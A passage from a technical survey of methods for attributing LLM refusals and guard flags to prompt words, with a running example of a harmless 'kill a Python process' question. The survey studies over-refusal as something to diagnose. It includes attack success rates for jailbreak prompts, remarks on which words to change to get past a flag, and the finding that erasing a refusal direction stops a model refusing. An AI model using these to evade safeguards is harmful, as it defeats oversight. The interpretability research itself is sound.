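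The tool works on closed models. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer about what a character would expect to find in a labelled box. The label's tokens scored about 0.09 each, while "word", in the closing instruction "Answer in 1 word", scored 0.31. Leap Laboratories changed the instruction and got a better answer, which is some evidence that the high-scoring word was important.

### The damage done by deletion

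Deleting "kill" from the administrator's question breaks its grammar, and deleting "restart" from "How do I restart the Python process on my server?" leaves the same broken string. Suppose a guard gives the question a score of 0.90 with "kill" and 0.05 with "restart", and gives the broken string 0.60. The removal effect is then 0.30 for "kill" and −0.55 for "restart".

The number may be negative because deleting "restart" leaves a sentence without a verb, and not because the word makes the prompt much safer. Subtracting the effect of "restart" from the effect of "kill" gives 0.85, the effect of writing "kill" instead of "restart", because both deletions leave the same broken string and its score cancels out. The scores don't cancel when the analyst compares two words of the same prompt, because each deletion leaves a different string. Deleting a verb can make a sentence ungrammatical when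 deleting an adjective would not, so the verb's score may include a much larger effect from broken grammar.

Liu and colleagues avoid masking sensitive words during training because masking disrupts the grammar and coherence of the request. Their attribution step also masks words, so the same problem affects its scores. For training, they instead have GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain the high-scoring words. Such requests could also check an attribution. If a model refuses an ordinary question about defending against an exploit, but answers when "exploit" is replaced with "fault", the word matters even when the intent is harmless.

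### Replacing words with plausible alternatives

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, so that the text stays readable. At each step, it replaces a random 30% of the prompt's tokens and measures how far the probability of one target output token falls. It then raises the importance scores of the tokens it replaced and lowers those of the tokens it kept, by an amount that depends on the fall. If the probability rises instead, it lowers the scores of the replaced tokens and raises the others.

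The procedure stops once the high-scoring tokens are nearly enough to produce the output. ReAGent tests this by replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and checking whether the original output token is among the model's three most likely predictions. It then averages the scores from three runs with different random choices.

A run took between 108 and 364 steps on average with RoBERTa's replacements, depending on the model. It took 1,554 to 2,810 steps with random words of the same part of speech, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words from the whole vocabulary. Each step needs at least one pass through the model, so even the fastest case takes over 300 passes for one output token. Leave-one-out would take about 50 on prompts of this length. Zhao and Shan report that ReAGent was more faithful than seven other methods in most comparisons, but leave-one-out was not among the seven.

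Unlike leave-one-out, replacing several tokens at once can reveal synonyms that stand in for each other. In a long prompt, about 9% of the random selections (30% of 30%) will include both words in a given pair of synonyms. Replacing both may make the refusal less likely, in which case both words gain credit.

A plausible replacement can also hide a word's effect. RoBERTa predicts words that fit the context, so if the rest of a prompt is violent, its replacement for a violent word may be violent too. The guard's score would then hardly change, even if the original word contributed a lot to it.

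Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over every token in the vocabulary:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\sum_w q_i(w)\,P(y\mid x_{i\to w})}.$$

Here $y$ is the response and $q_i(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $i$, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so $q_i$ is calculated with Bayes' rule. Each candidate $w$'s probability after the preceding text is multiplied by the probability of the following text given $w$, and the products are rescaled to sum to one.

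Suppose the administrator's question gets a certain refusal with probability 0.50, the version with "stop" gets it with probability 0.02, and "kill" and "stop" are the only words that fit. If the rest of the question makes "kill" 30% likely, the average in the denominator is 0.164 and the score of "kill" is 1.11. If it makes "kill" 90% likely, the average is 0.452 and the score is 0.10. In both cases, replacing "kill" with "stop" lowers the probability of the refusal from 0.50 to 0.02.

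The low score arises because the average includes the original word. The denominator is at least $q_i(x_i)P(y\mid x)$, where $x_i$ is the original token, so

$$A_i\le-\log q_i(x_i).$$

A word that the context makes 90% likely can't score above 0.105, even if every alternative would prevent the refusal. Shilpika and colleagues find that tokens with scores near zero are mostly those that the context makes predictable. The score therefore measures how much a word adds to what the rest of the prompt already implies. That is reasonable to measure, but a user whose question was blocked wants to know what to change, which may be a predictable word.

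A negative score means the response would have been more likely with other words in that position. In one prompt for a small Llama model, the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" gave a more coherent reply.

The method takes a lot of computation, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has two million altered versions. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely tokens to reduce the computation, which might make the method practical for flagged outputs. They tested eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts unrelated to refusals. On six of the models, their scores usually beat or came close to those of five other methods, including ReAGent and occlusion, a general name for masking or removing parts of an input, but seven prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

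### When two words act together

The effect of removing a word is hardest to interpret when it depends on which other words are present. Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the words in the set $S$ are present, with a score of 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. A guard might flag a prompt only if it contains both "kill" and "person", or it might flag any prompt that contains either of two violent synonyms.

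| Measure, for each word | Flag needs both words | Either word suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the word alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of the pair | +1 | −1 |

As described earlier, leave-one-out counts the shared effect of two words twice when the flag needs both, and misses it when either word alone is enough.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who worked together. For a prompt, it is the average change in the score when a word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose the prompt has two words, which can be added in two orders. If both words are required to trigger the flag, the second word added raises the score from 0 to 1. If either word is enough, the first word added raises it from 0 to 1. In both cases, each word changes the score by 1 in one order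 and by 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

For $n$ words, the formula given in *Genshin* (2024), a paper on defending text classifiers against altered text, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The Shapley values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full prompt and an empty one, whereas the removal effects in the two examples add up to 2 and 0.

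This tidy total conceals what a user most needs to know. If the flag needs both words, changing either one is enough to get past it. If either suffices, the user has to change both. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 in each case, but the interaction term separates them:

$$I_{AB}=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing).$$

To measure the interaction between words $A$ and $B$, score each run 1 if the output is flagged and 0 if not, then take the score with both words, subtract the score with each word alone, and add the score with neither. The result is $1-0-0+0=+1$ when the flag requires both words, and $1-1-1+0=-1$ when either suffices. In a longer prompt, the analyst can compute the same quantity with all the other words left in place, by removing $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Checking every pair in a 20-word prompt takes 211 runs (the full prompt, 20 single removals and 190 double ones).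 Computing the exact Shapley values would take $2^{20}$ runs, or about a million.

The interaction also equals the leave-one-out effect of a word minus its effect when added alone, since $v(AB)-v(B)$ minus $v(A)-v(\varnothing)$ is the same expression. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, make use of this comparison for whole sentences. For each test case they write a safe reply $y^+$ and a violating one $y^-$, and compute the margin

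$$M(x)=\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y^-|}\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where dividing by the number of tokens stops the longer reply from scoring lower just because of its length. This is a contrastive target made from log-probabilities, with no embeddings involved. They delete each sentence from the full prompt, and separately add each one to a minimal prompt that contains only the task.

In a case about a client's social security number, deleting a sentence that conveyed urgency raised the margin most. Another sentence, about conflicting instructions, made the full prompt slightly safer but made the minimal prompt less safe. Its effect therefore depends on the other sentences, and leave-one-out alone would have made it look protective.

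After several edits, the margin rose by 14.41. This seems more likely to be a total than an average per token, since an average that large would mean the odds in favour of the safe reply rose about 1.8 million times at every token. The experiments used one model with a billion parameters, five kinds of case and five reworded requests for each. The results on the reworded requests are also margins between prepared replies, not judgements of what the model itself wrote.

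### TokenSHAP

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most prompts. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates them for generated text by running the model on every leave-one-out prompt and a random sample of other subsets. The value $v(S)$ is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the response to subset $S$ and the response to the full prompt. TF-IDF vectors count words and give rare ones more weight. A token's score is the average value of the subsets that contain it minus the average value of those that don't.

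That difference is not generally a Shapley value. If the only prompts are the leave-one-out ones, and $v_j$ is the value without token $j$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_j-v_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}v_j-\frac{n}{n-1}\,v_i.$$

The sum on the right is the same for every token, so the ranking is the same as the leave-one-out ranking. With every subset included, the difference of averages (which game theorists call the Banzhaf value) gives all subsets equal weight, unlike the Shapley formula. If a flag needs three words, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. TokenSHAP rescales its final scores, which removes the discrepancy in this example but not in general.

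As printed, the algorithm never draws any random subsets, because it caps the total number of prompts at $n$, the number of leave-one-out prompts. This is presumably a mistake, since Horovicz and Goldshmidt report experiments with different sampling rates. They found that a few extra subsets could add noise without improving accuracy. The extra subsets helped only at sampling ratios of about 0.4 or higher, and a ratio of 0.4 requires about 400,000 prompts for 20 tokens.

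The TokenSHAP paper tested its scores by inserting random words into ordinary instructions and checking whether they scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should show no gap on average, so noise alone seems to have produced a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

Subset methods also make broken text a much bigger problem. Most subsets of a prompt omit about half its words, so the administrator's question might become "How kill Python my". A token's score then depends largely on how the model responds to fragments that nobody would send.

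### ConceptX

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) designed ConceptX to reduce this damage. Their paper, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, describes a method that scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leaves words such as "the" and "of" in place. ConceptX finds the content words with a parser, then looks them up in ConceptNet, a graph of over 8 million concepts and the relations between them. Words with more links count as richer in meaning. ConceptX can score only the richest of these words, but usually scores all of them.

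It then forms coalitions, which are subsets of the content words that stay in the prompt. As in TokenSHAP, these include every leave-one-out case and a random sample of others. For the words outside the coalition, there are three options:

- Removal deletes them.
- Neutral replacement uses substitutes written by GPT-4o mini, which has instructions to keep the grammar intact and avoid synonyms.
- Antonym replacement takes opposites from ConceptNet, or a random word if it lists none.

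The model responds to each altered prompt, and a sentence encoder turns the response $f(S)$ into an embedding. The value of the coalition is

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(e(f(S)),\,e(t)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is usually the model's response to the original prompt. It can also be a reference text or the name of a quality, such as "harmful". A word's score is the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average of those that don't.

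Neutral replacements are hard to find, even when a model is instructed to supply them. For a film review with the phrase "lend some dignity to a dumb story", GPT-4o mini replaced "lend" with "give", "dumb" with "silly" and "story" with "narrative". These are near-synonyms, so the test would understate the importance of "dumb". Antonyms change the meaning too much. If "kill" became "revive" in the administrator's question, a lower guard score would reflect both the removal of a violent word and the addition of a benevolent one.

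Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini. In one test, a prompt included "You are a woman." or "You are a man.", followed by a request likely to invite stereotypes. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases on all three models, compared with fewer than 10% for TokenSHAP. But ConceptX ranks only content words, so it has fewer to rank. "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has about four, and ranking four words at random would put "woman" in the top two half the time. TokenSHAP's rate is still poor, since ranking all eight words at random would put "woman" in the top two 25% of the time.

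Amara and colleagues removed each method's top word from film reviews and measured the change in predicted sentiment. Removing TokenSHAP's choice changed the sentiment more than removing that of the best version of ConceptX with Gemma (0.333 against 0.297) and GPT-4o mini (0.348 against 0.291). With Mistral, ConceptX did better (0.253 against 0.236). They suggest that some models rely more on function words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX never scores. This is a serious gap for safety work, where a "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. However, a separate classifier judged the edited reviews, so the results reflect which words matter to that classifier rather than to the three models.

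The safety test used 1,113 prompts written to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each attribution method chose one word to remove, and a guard model then classified the new response as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of responses classified as unsafe.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.463 |
| Remove a random token | 0.383 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 0.328 |
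| ConceptX, target "harmful", neutral replacement | 0.315 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 |
| ConceptX, original response, neutral replacement | 0.281 |
| ConceptX, original response, removal | 0.242 |
| Remove the word GPT-4o mini names | 0.233 |
| Add a safety reminder to the prompt | 0.223 |

The best version of ConceptX nearly halved the attack success rate. Asking GPT-4o mini for the most harmful word lowered the rate slightly more and needed no coalitions. The safety reminder, which doesn't identify any word, lowered it the most. Replacing ConceptX's top word with an antonym instead of removing it gave a rate of 0.308. Amara and colleagues explain that harmful words are often nouns without antonyms, so ConceptX frequently substituted a random word.

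Removing a random token accounts for 0.080 of the 0.221 reduction. That token can be a comma or "the", but ConceptX always removes a content word, which is more likely to change the request. A fairer control would remove a random *content* word. Without it, the figures don't show how much of the remaining reduction comes from ConceptX's scores and how much from considering only content words.

### Similarity as a readout

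Unlike similarity attribution, ConceptX changes the prompt, runs the model again and uses cosine similarity only to measure how much the response changed. A word whose embedding is close to that of "murder" will therefore score near zero if changing it makes no difference to the response.

Even when the replacements are sound, cosine similarity can understate the effect of the word that caused a refusal. Suppose the model refuses the administrator's question, and replacing "kill" with "stop" gets a helpful answer. Both responses discuss a Python process on a server, so their cosine might be 0.75. Replacing "Python" with "printer" gets another refusal, now about a printer, with a cosine of 0.60 to the original. Scored as 1 minus the cosine, "Python" gets 0.40 and "kill" gets 0.25, because the change of topic lowered the cosine more than the end of the refusal did.

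Research on judging the safety of responses suggests that the problem is real. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) scored responses by their cosine similarity to the average embedding of known safe responses, using four encoders, including both of those tested with ConceptX. The test compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so differences in topic could not help tell them apart. On two human-labeled sets, the AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On one of these sets, response length did better, at 0.595.

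The embeddings did contain some information about safety. When Kadadekar scored responses along the average safe embedding minus the average unsafe one, the AUROC rose to between 0.588 and 0.738. The subtraction helps because it removes what the two groups share. Suppose the average safe embedding is $(0.6,0.1)$ and the average unsafe one is $(0.8,-0.1)$, where the first coordinate represents the shared topic. The unsafe average extends further along the safe direction (0.77) than the safe average does (0.61), so scoring by closeness to "safe" ranks unsafe responses higher. The dot product with the difference, $(-0.2,0.2)$, is −0.10 for the safe average and −0.18 for the unsafe one, so the safe average ranks higher.

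ConceptX usually compares each response with one original response, not with an average, so these figures don't measure its error rate. They do suggest using two reference texts when explaining a refusal:

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(e(f(S)),e(t_{\text{refuse}})\bigr)-\cos\bigl(e(f(S)),e(t_{\text{comply}})\bigr).$$

If both references concern the same Python process, a change of topic should affect the two cosines similarly, so its effects should mostly cancel. An analyst who only wants to know whether the model refused can skip embeddings and have a classifier label each new response as a refusal or an answer.

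The main faithfulness test in Amara and colleagues can't detect this kind of error. It keeps a prompt's highest-scoring words, replaces the rest with ellipses, and measures the cosine similarity between the new response and the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP on all three models, most clearly when the test kept more than half the words. But ConceptX scores words using the same kind of cosine similarity. In the printer example, it would rank "Python" above "kill" because "Python" keeps the response on topic, and keeping "Python" would improve its test result for the same reason.

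## When the flagged output is a long response

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. In the administrator's case, the model might begin its reasoning with "The user wants to kill something" and refuse ten sentences later. The refusal may depend mostly on that first sentence, which depends on the word "kill" in the prompt. A method that scores only the direct link from the prompt to the refusal would give "kill" a very low score.

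In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts scattered through a long text, then used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to explain its final answers. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The share of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%, even though the ranking excluded the model's own tokens.

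### First token, flagged span or whole response

Attributing only the first token of the response takes the least compute. This works for models whose first word determines whether they refuse, but not for reasoning models that open with "Okay" and refuse later.

A second option is the log-probability of the flagged span, such as the sentence that triggered an output filter, given all the text before it. This is the most specific target, but like the refusal score in *DeShortcut-Align*, it holds the reasoning fixed, so it misses any effect a prompt word had by changing the reasoning.

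The log-probability of the whole response avoids this problem, because it splits into two terms:

$$\log p(r,a\mid x)=\log p(r\mid x)+\log p(a\mid x,r),$$

where $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer. A word that made the reasoning more likely gets credit through the first term, even if the answer depends only on the reasoning. But a long chain of reasoning can outweigh the refusal in the total. Suppose masking one word lowers the log-probability of each token in a ten-token refusal by 1, for a total of 10. Masking another word lowers each of 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01, for a total of 20. The second word ranks higher, although it may only have affected the style of the reasoning.

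### Adding up the paths

An analyst can keep the flagged span as the target and still credit words that acted through the reasoning. Divide the prompt into parts and the response into steps, which may be tokens or sentences. Let $P_{tj}$ be the direct influence of prompt part $j$ on step $t$, and $G_{ts}$ the direct influence of an earlier step $s$ on step $t$. The total influence of a prompt part is its direct influence plus what it contributes through each earlier step:

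$$T_{tj}=P_{tj}+\sum_{s<t}G_{ts}\,T_{sj}.$$

In matrix form this is $T=P+GT$, so

$$T=(I-G)^{-1}P=P+GP+G^2P+\dots$$

The term $P$ covers direct influence, $GP$ covers paths through one earlier step, $G^2P$ covers paths through two, and so on. The series ends because a step can influence only later steps and the response has a finite number of them.

Suppose the prompt has two parts: $p_1$, the question about killing a process, and $p_2$, an instruction to explain every command. Step 1, a sentence of reasoning, draws 0.8 on $p_1$ and 0.2 on $p_2$. Step 2, the flagged one, draws 0.9 on step 1 and 0.1 on $p_2$. Then

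$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.9&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the influences on the flagged step are as follows.

| Prompt part | Direct | Through step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $p_2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.28 |

The ranking reverses. Going by the direct scores, the administrator would rewrite the instruction and leave the question alone.

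The calculation assumes that scores can be multiplied along a path, which is correct for probabilities under certain conditions. For example, if including $p_1$ raises the chance of step 1 by 0.8, and step 1 raises the chance of the flag by 0.9 whether or not $p_1$ is present, then $p_1$ raises the chance of the flag through step 1 by 0.72.

The multiplication fails when a step carries several pieces of information. Step 1 might take its subject from $p_1$ and its tone from $p_2$. The real influence of $p_1$ through step 1 is then 0 if the flagged step depends only on the tone and 0.9 if it depends only on the subject, but the formula gives 0.72 in both cases. Smaller steps reduce this mixing, but even a single token's vector can carry information from many earlier words.

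The scores may also be in units that don't multiply. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates direct influences by deleting each part of the prompt and each step of the response in turn, and recording how the log-probabilities of later steps change. Each deletion takes one pass, which scores all the later steps, so a prompt of 10 sentences and a response of 40 steps need only 50 passes besides the original. Suppose deleting $p_1$ lowers the log-probability of step 1 by 2, and deleting step 1 lowers that of the flagged step by 3. The product, 6, doesn't measure the effect of $p_1$ on the flag, because making a step less likely is different from deleting it.

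### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) turns the scores into shares before multiplying them. Its method, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to each sentence of the response to score all the text before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. It then adds up the paths as above, and the totals for the prompt also add up to 1.

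Dividing by the sum hides how strong each influence was. Raw scores of 0.008 and 0.002 become 0.8 and 0.2, so a sentence the model would have written after almost any prompt passes on as much credit as one that depended heavily on the prompt. Setting negative scores to zero loses other effects. If "kill" makes a reassuring sentence less likely, and that sentence would have made a refusal less likely, then "kill" makes the refusal more likely through two negative links, both of which CAGE drops.

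Walker and Ewetz defend these restrictions by arguing that unrestricted scores can grow without limit or cancel out along the paths. In their tests on Qwen 3 8B, removing the restrictions made CAGE worse with leave-one-out scores. With scores that combine attention and integrated gradients, letting the shares sum to something other than 1 made CAGE very slightly better, so the case for the restrictions depends on the underlying method.

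The main experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The models copied some of the facts listed in a prompt, solved arithmetic problems, and answered questions from MorehopQA that require several facts. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct approach, which adds up each prompt sentence's direct scores and ignores influence between generated sentences. They used deletion tests, which mask the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and track how fast the probability of the output falls.

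On the fact-copying and MorehopQA tasks with the two 8-billion-parameter models, CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 11%. The gains vary a lot. With ReAGent on Qwen 3 8B, one deletion score fell from 0.307 to 0.233 on MorehopQA (lower is better). With another method on the fact-copying task, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. The 40 comparisons reuse two models and two sets of prompts, so they provide less evidence than 40 separate experiments would.

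Walker and Ewetz knew which prompt sentences mattered in the arithmetic problems because they had inserted the irrelevant ones themselves. They measured how many relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. Methods that spread credit evenly do better on this measure, and adding up many paths may make scores more even whether or not the sentences mattered equally.

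### FlashTrace

Scoring every token of a long response against every earlier token is slow. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, scores a whole span at once. An attention layer adds $\lambda_{ij}v_j$ to position $i$, where $v_j$ is the vector from position $j$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ its weight. The contribution of position $j$ to a span $S$ is therefore

$$z_j=\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_{ij}v_j=v_j\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_{ij}.$$

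FlashTrace adds up the weights first and handles the long vector $v_j$ only once, however many tokens the span has. It then scores position $j$ by how much the span's combined vector $y$ would shrink without that contribution:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z_j\rVert_1\bigr),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.

The first pass assigns credit for the final answer to the prompt and the reasoning tokens. A second pass traces the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first, and FlashTrace adds the credit this gives the prompt to its first-pass credit. More passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra in their experiments. If 90% of the credit went to reasoning tokens each time, the prompt would receive 0.1 from the first pass and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the second. The remaining 0.81 would stay with the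 reasoning tokens. The ranking of prompt words may still be right, but only if tracing that remainder along longer paths would favour the same words.

With 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. This speed comes with some loss of accuracy. On MorehopQA, a version that traced every token separately took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and had a better deletion score, 0.116 against 0.128. FlashTrace was most useful on tasks that required the model to follow a chain of variable assignments. In one of these, it ranked 69.8% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 21.2% for the next best method. On a set of mathematics problems, its deletion score was only slightly better, at 0.348 against 0.354.

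Pan and colleagues caution that their scores measure how much information a token passes on, not its direct causal effect. A word could pass a lot of information to the refusal without changing whether the model refuses.

### Explaining the whole response in one pass

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can explain the whole response without building a graph of paths. It scores the same response twice, once after the original prompt and once after a prompt whose words are replaced with an end-of-sequence token. It then works backwards through the network, using the change in each operation's output divided by the change in its input, rather than the slope at one point that ordinary gradients use. When both factors of a product change, it splits their shared effect equally. In the invented guard that multiplies a violence total by a people total, this gives "kill" 0.46 and "person"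 0.53 with a zero baseline, the same as integrated gradients.

The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change in log-probability. They include some of the prompt's influence through the reasoning, because the model's internal vectors at the reasoning tokens change with the prompt even though the tokens stay the same, but they can't include the effect of the model generating different reasoning.

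On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 11 by another. FlashTrace did better than DeltaTrace by the first measure on all three tasks that required several items. The comparison may favour DeltaTrace because the deletion tests rescored the whole response, which DeltaTrace explains, whereas FlashTrace starts from the final answer. The two methods took about the same time.

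### Pictures and words together

In a model that accepts pictures, the prompt also includes image tokens, each representing a small patch of the picture. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods often rank option letters and punctuation above the patches that show what the question is about. In one example, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all the paths.

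Their method, VTRACE, first scores each pair of tokens by how closely one token's contribution matches the update at the other. It subtracts the average contribution of image tokens from each image token, and does the same for text, so that the scores reflect what is distinctive about a token. It then adds up all the paths, with a weight $\gamma$ that depends on their length:

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I,$$

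where $W$ holds the pairwise scores, divided by the largest of them. The final score of a token also counts paths that begin earlier and pass through it. A late prompt word can therefore score highly for relaying the influence of earlier words, which differs from the total influence in $(I-G)^{-1}P$.

VTRACE divides credit between the picture and the text by masking each separately, then both together. Suppose the response's log-probability falls by 20 without the picture, 50 without the text and 60 without either. The picture's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(20+60-50)=15$ and the text's is 45, so the image tokens together get a quarter of the credit. For a flagged response, this split would be a useful first check on whether to examine the picture or the words. The split doesn't change the order of tokens within either group.

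Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. When they masked image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average deletion score was 18.0% lower than the best competing result. In the reverse test, which restores the highest-ranked tokens first, its score was 7.1% higher. Leaving out the path sum raised the deletion score the most, from 0.187 to 0.273, while leaving out the division between image and text raised it only to 0.200. A typical run took 0.24 seconds for one target span and 0.26 for every generated token.

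These tests used general reasoning questions, as did the main tests of CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace. The results support tracing influence through generated text, but don't show how well any of the methods explains a refusal.

### A different chain on each run

Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different outcome. Wei and colleagues distinguish effects within one fixed chain of reasoning from effects on the range of chains a model might write. They study the first kind, which takes far less computation to measure.

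The two kinds can give completely different results. Suppose the administrator's question leads to suspicious reasoning in 80% of runs and to ordinary reasoning in the rest. The model refuses 90% of the time after suspicious reasoning and 10% of the time after ordinary reasoning, so it refuses in 74% of all runs. With "stop" instead of "kill", only 10% of runs have suspicious reasoning, and the refusal rate is 18%. Using "kill" rather than "stop" therefore raises the refusal rate by 56 percentage points. But if the refusal rate after a given chain of reasoning is the same with either word, a test that keeps the chain fixed will show that "kill" has no effect.

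Measuring a word's effect on the refusal rate takes many runs. With 20 runs of each version of the prompt and a refusal rate near 74%, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the effect of "kill" but not an effect of 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 600 runs of each version for every word tested.

Averaging path scores over several runs is less of a problem, since the prompt parts stay the same even when the reasoning steps don't match up. Only flagged runs contain a flagged step to explain, though, so the average would show which prompt words influenced those runs, but not whether the same words were just as influential in the runs where the model answered.

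## Tracing a word's effect inside the model

Suppose replacing "kill" with "stop" gets the administrator an answer. This shows that the word mattered, but not how. The model may have represented the request as violent, or it may have learned to refuse anything that begins "How do I kill". The removal effect could be the same in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to examine the vectors the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the reply, which requires access to its weights.

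### The refusal direction

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in it that controls refusal. The usual way to compute the direction is to record the vector $h(x)$ at one layer and position for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then subtract the averages:

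$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}h(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}h(x).$$

Let $\hat r$ be $r$ rescaled to length 1. One can then erase the direction from a vector, or add some amount $c$ of it:

$$h\to h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,\qquad h\to h+c\,\hat r.$$

In a wide range of open models, erasing the direction stopped the model refusing, and adding it made the model refuse.

The two sets of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so $r$ may mix harmfulness with refusal. This matters for the administrator's question, which is harmless but refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction and breaks it down into smaller features. It finds these features using only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, which leaves out mistaken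 refusals like the administrator's.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

$$f=\phi(W_e h+b_e),\qquad h\approx b_d+\sum_j f_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_j$ is that feature's activation, the amount of it present in $h$. The function $\phi$ sets most activations to zero. Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$ and the vectors $b_e$, $b_d$ and $v_j$ to reconstruct $h$ accurately with few active features.

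A language model usually labels each feature by reading the texts on which the feature is most active. A label such as "sexual content" therefore describes when a feature is active, not how it affects the output.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with its value from another run. For the administrator's question, assuming that "kill" and "stop" are one token each, the steps are:

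1. Run the version with "stop" and store the vector at one position and layer.
2. Run the version with "kill", put the stored vector in the same place, and let the model finish.
3. Compare the target score with its value in the unpatched "kill" run.

Patching the input embedding of "kill" is the same as replacing the word, so a replacement test is patching at the lowest level of the model. Repeating the test at higher layers shows where the word's effect goes. Suppose the refusing logit minus the complying one is 4 with "kill" and −3 with "stop". Patching single vectors might give these scores (the numbers are invented):

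| Vector patched | Layer 3 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At "kill" | −2.6 | 3.7 |
| At the last template token | 3.9 | −2.5 |

In layer 3, most of the effect is still at the word's own position. By layer 15, it has moved to the last token of the chat template, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, so patching "kill" at that layer makes little difference.

An analyst can also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the vector alone:

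$$h_{\text{kill}}\to h_{\text{kill}}+\bigl(v\cdot h_{\text{stop}}-v\cdot h_{\text{kill}}\bigr)\,v.$$

With $v$ set to a feature's direction, this tests one feature at a time.

### Active, aligned or causal

A feature can be active on a word, point along the refusal direction, or affect the refusal when altered. None of these properties guarantees the others, as three invented features show.

| Feature | Activation on "kill" | Cosine with refusal direction | Change in score when set to zero |
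|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in a question | 9 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Violence | 6 | 0.08 | −3.1 |
| Legal warning | 0 | 0.45 | 0.0 |

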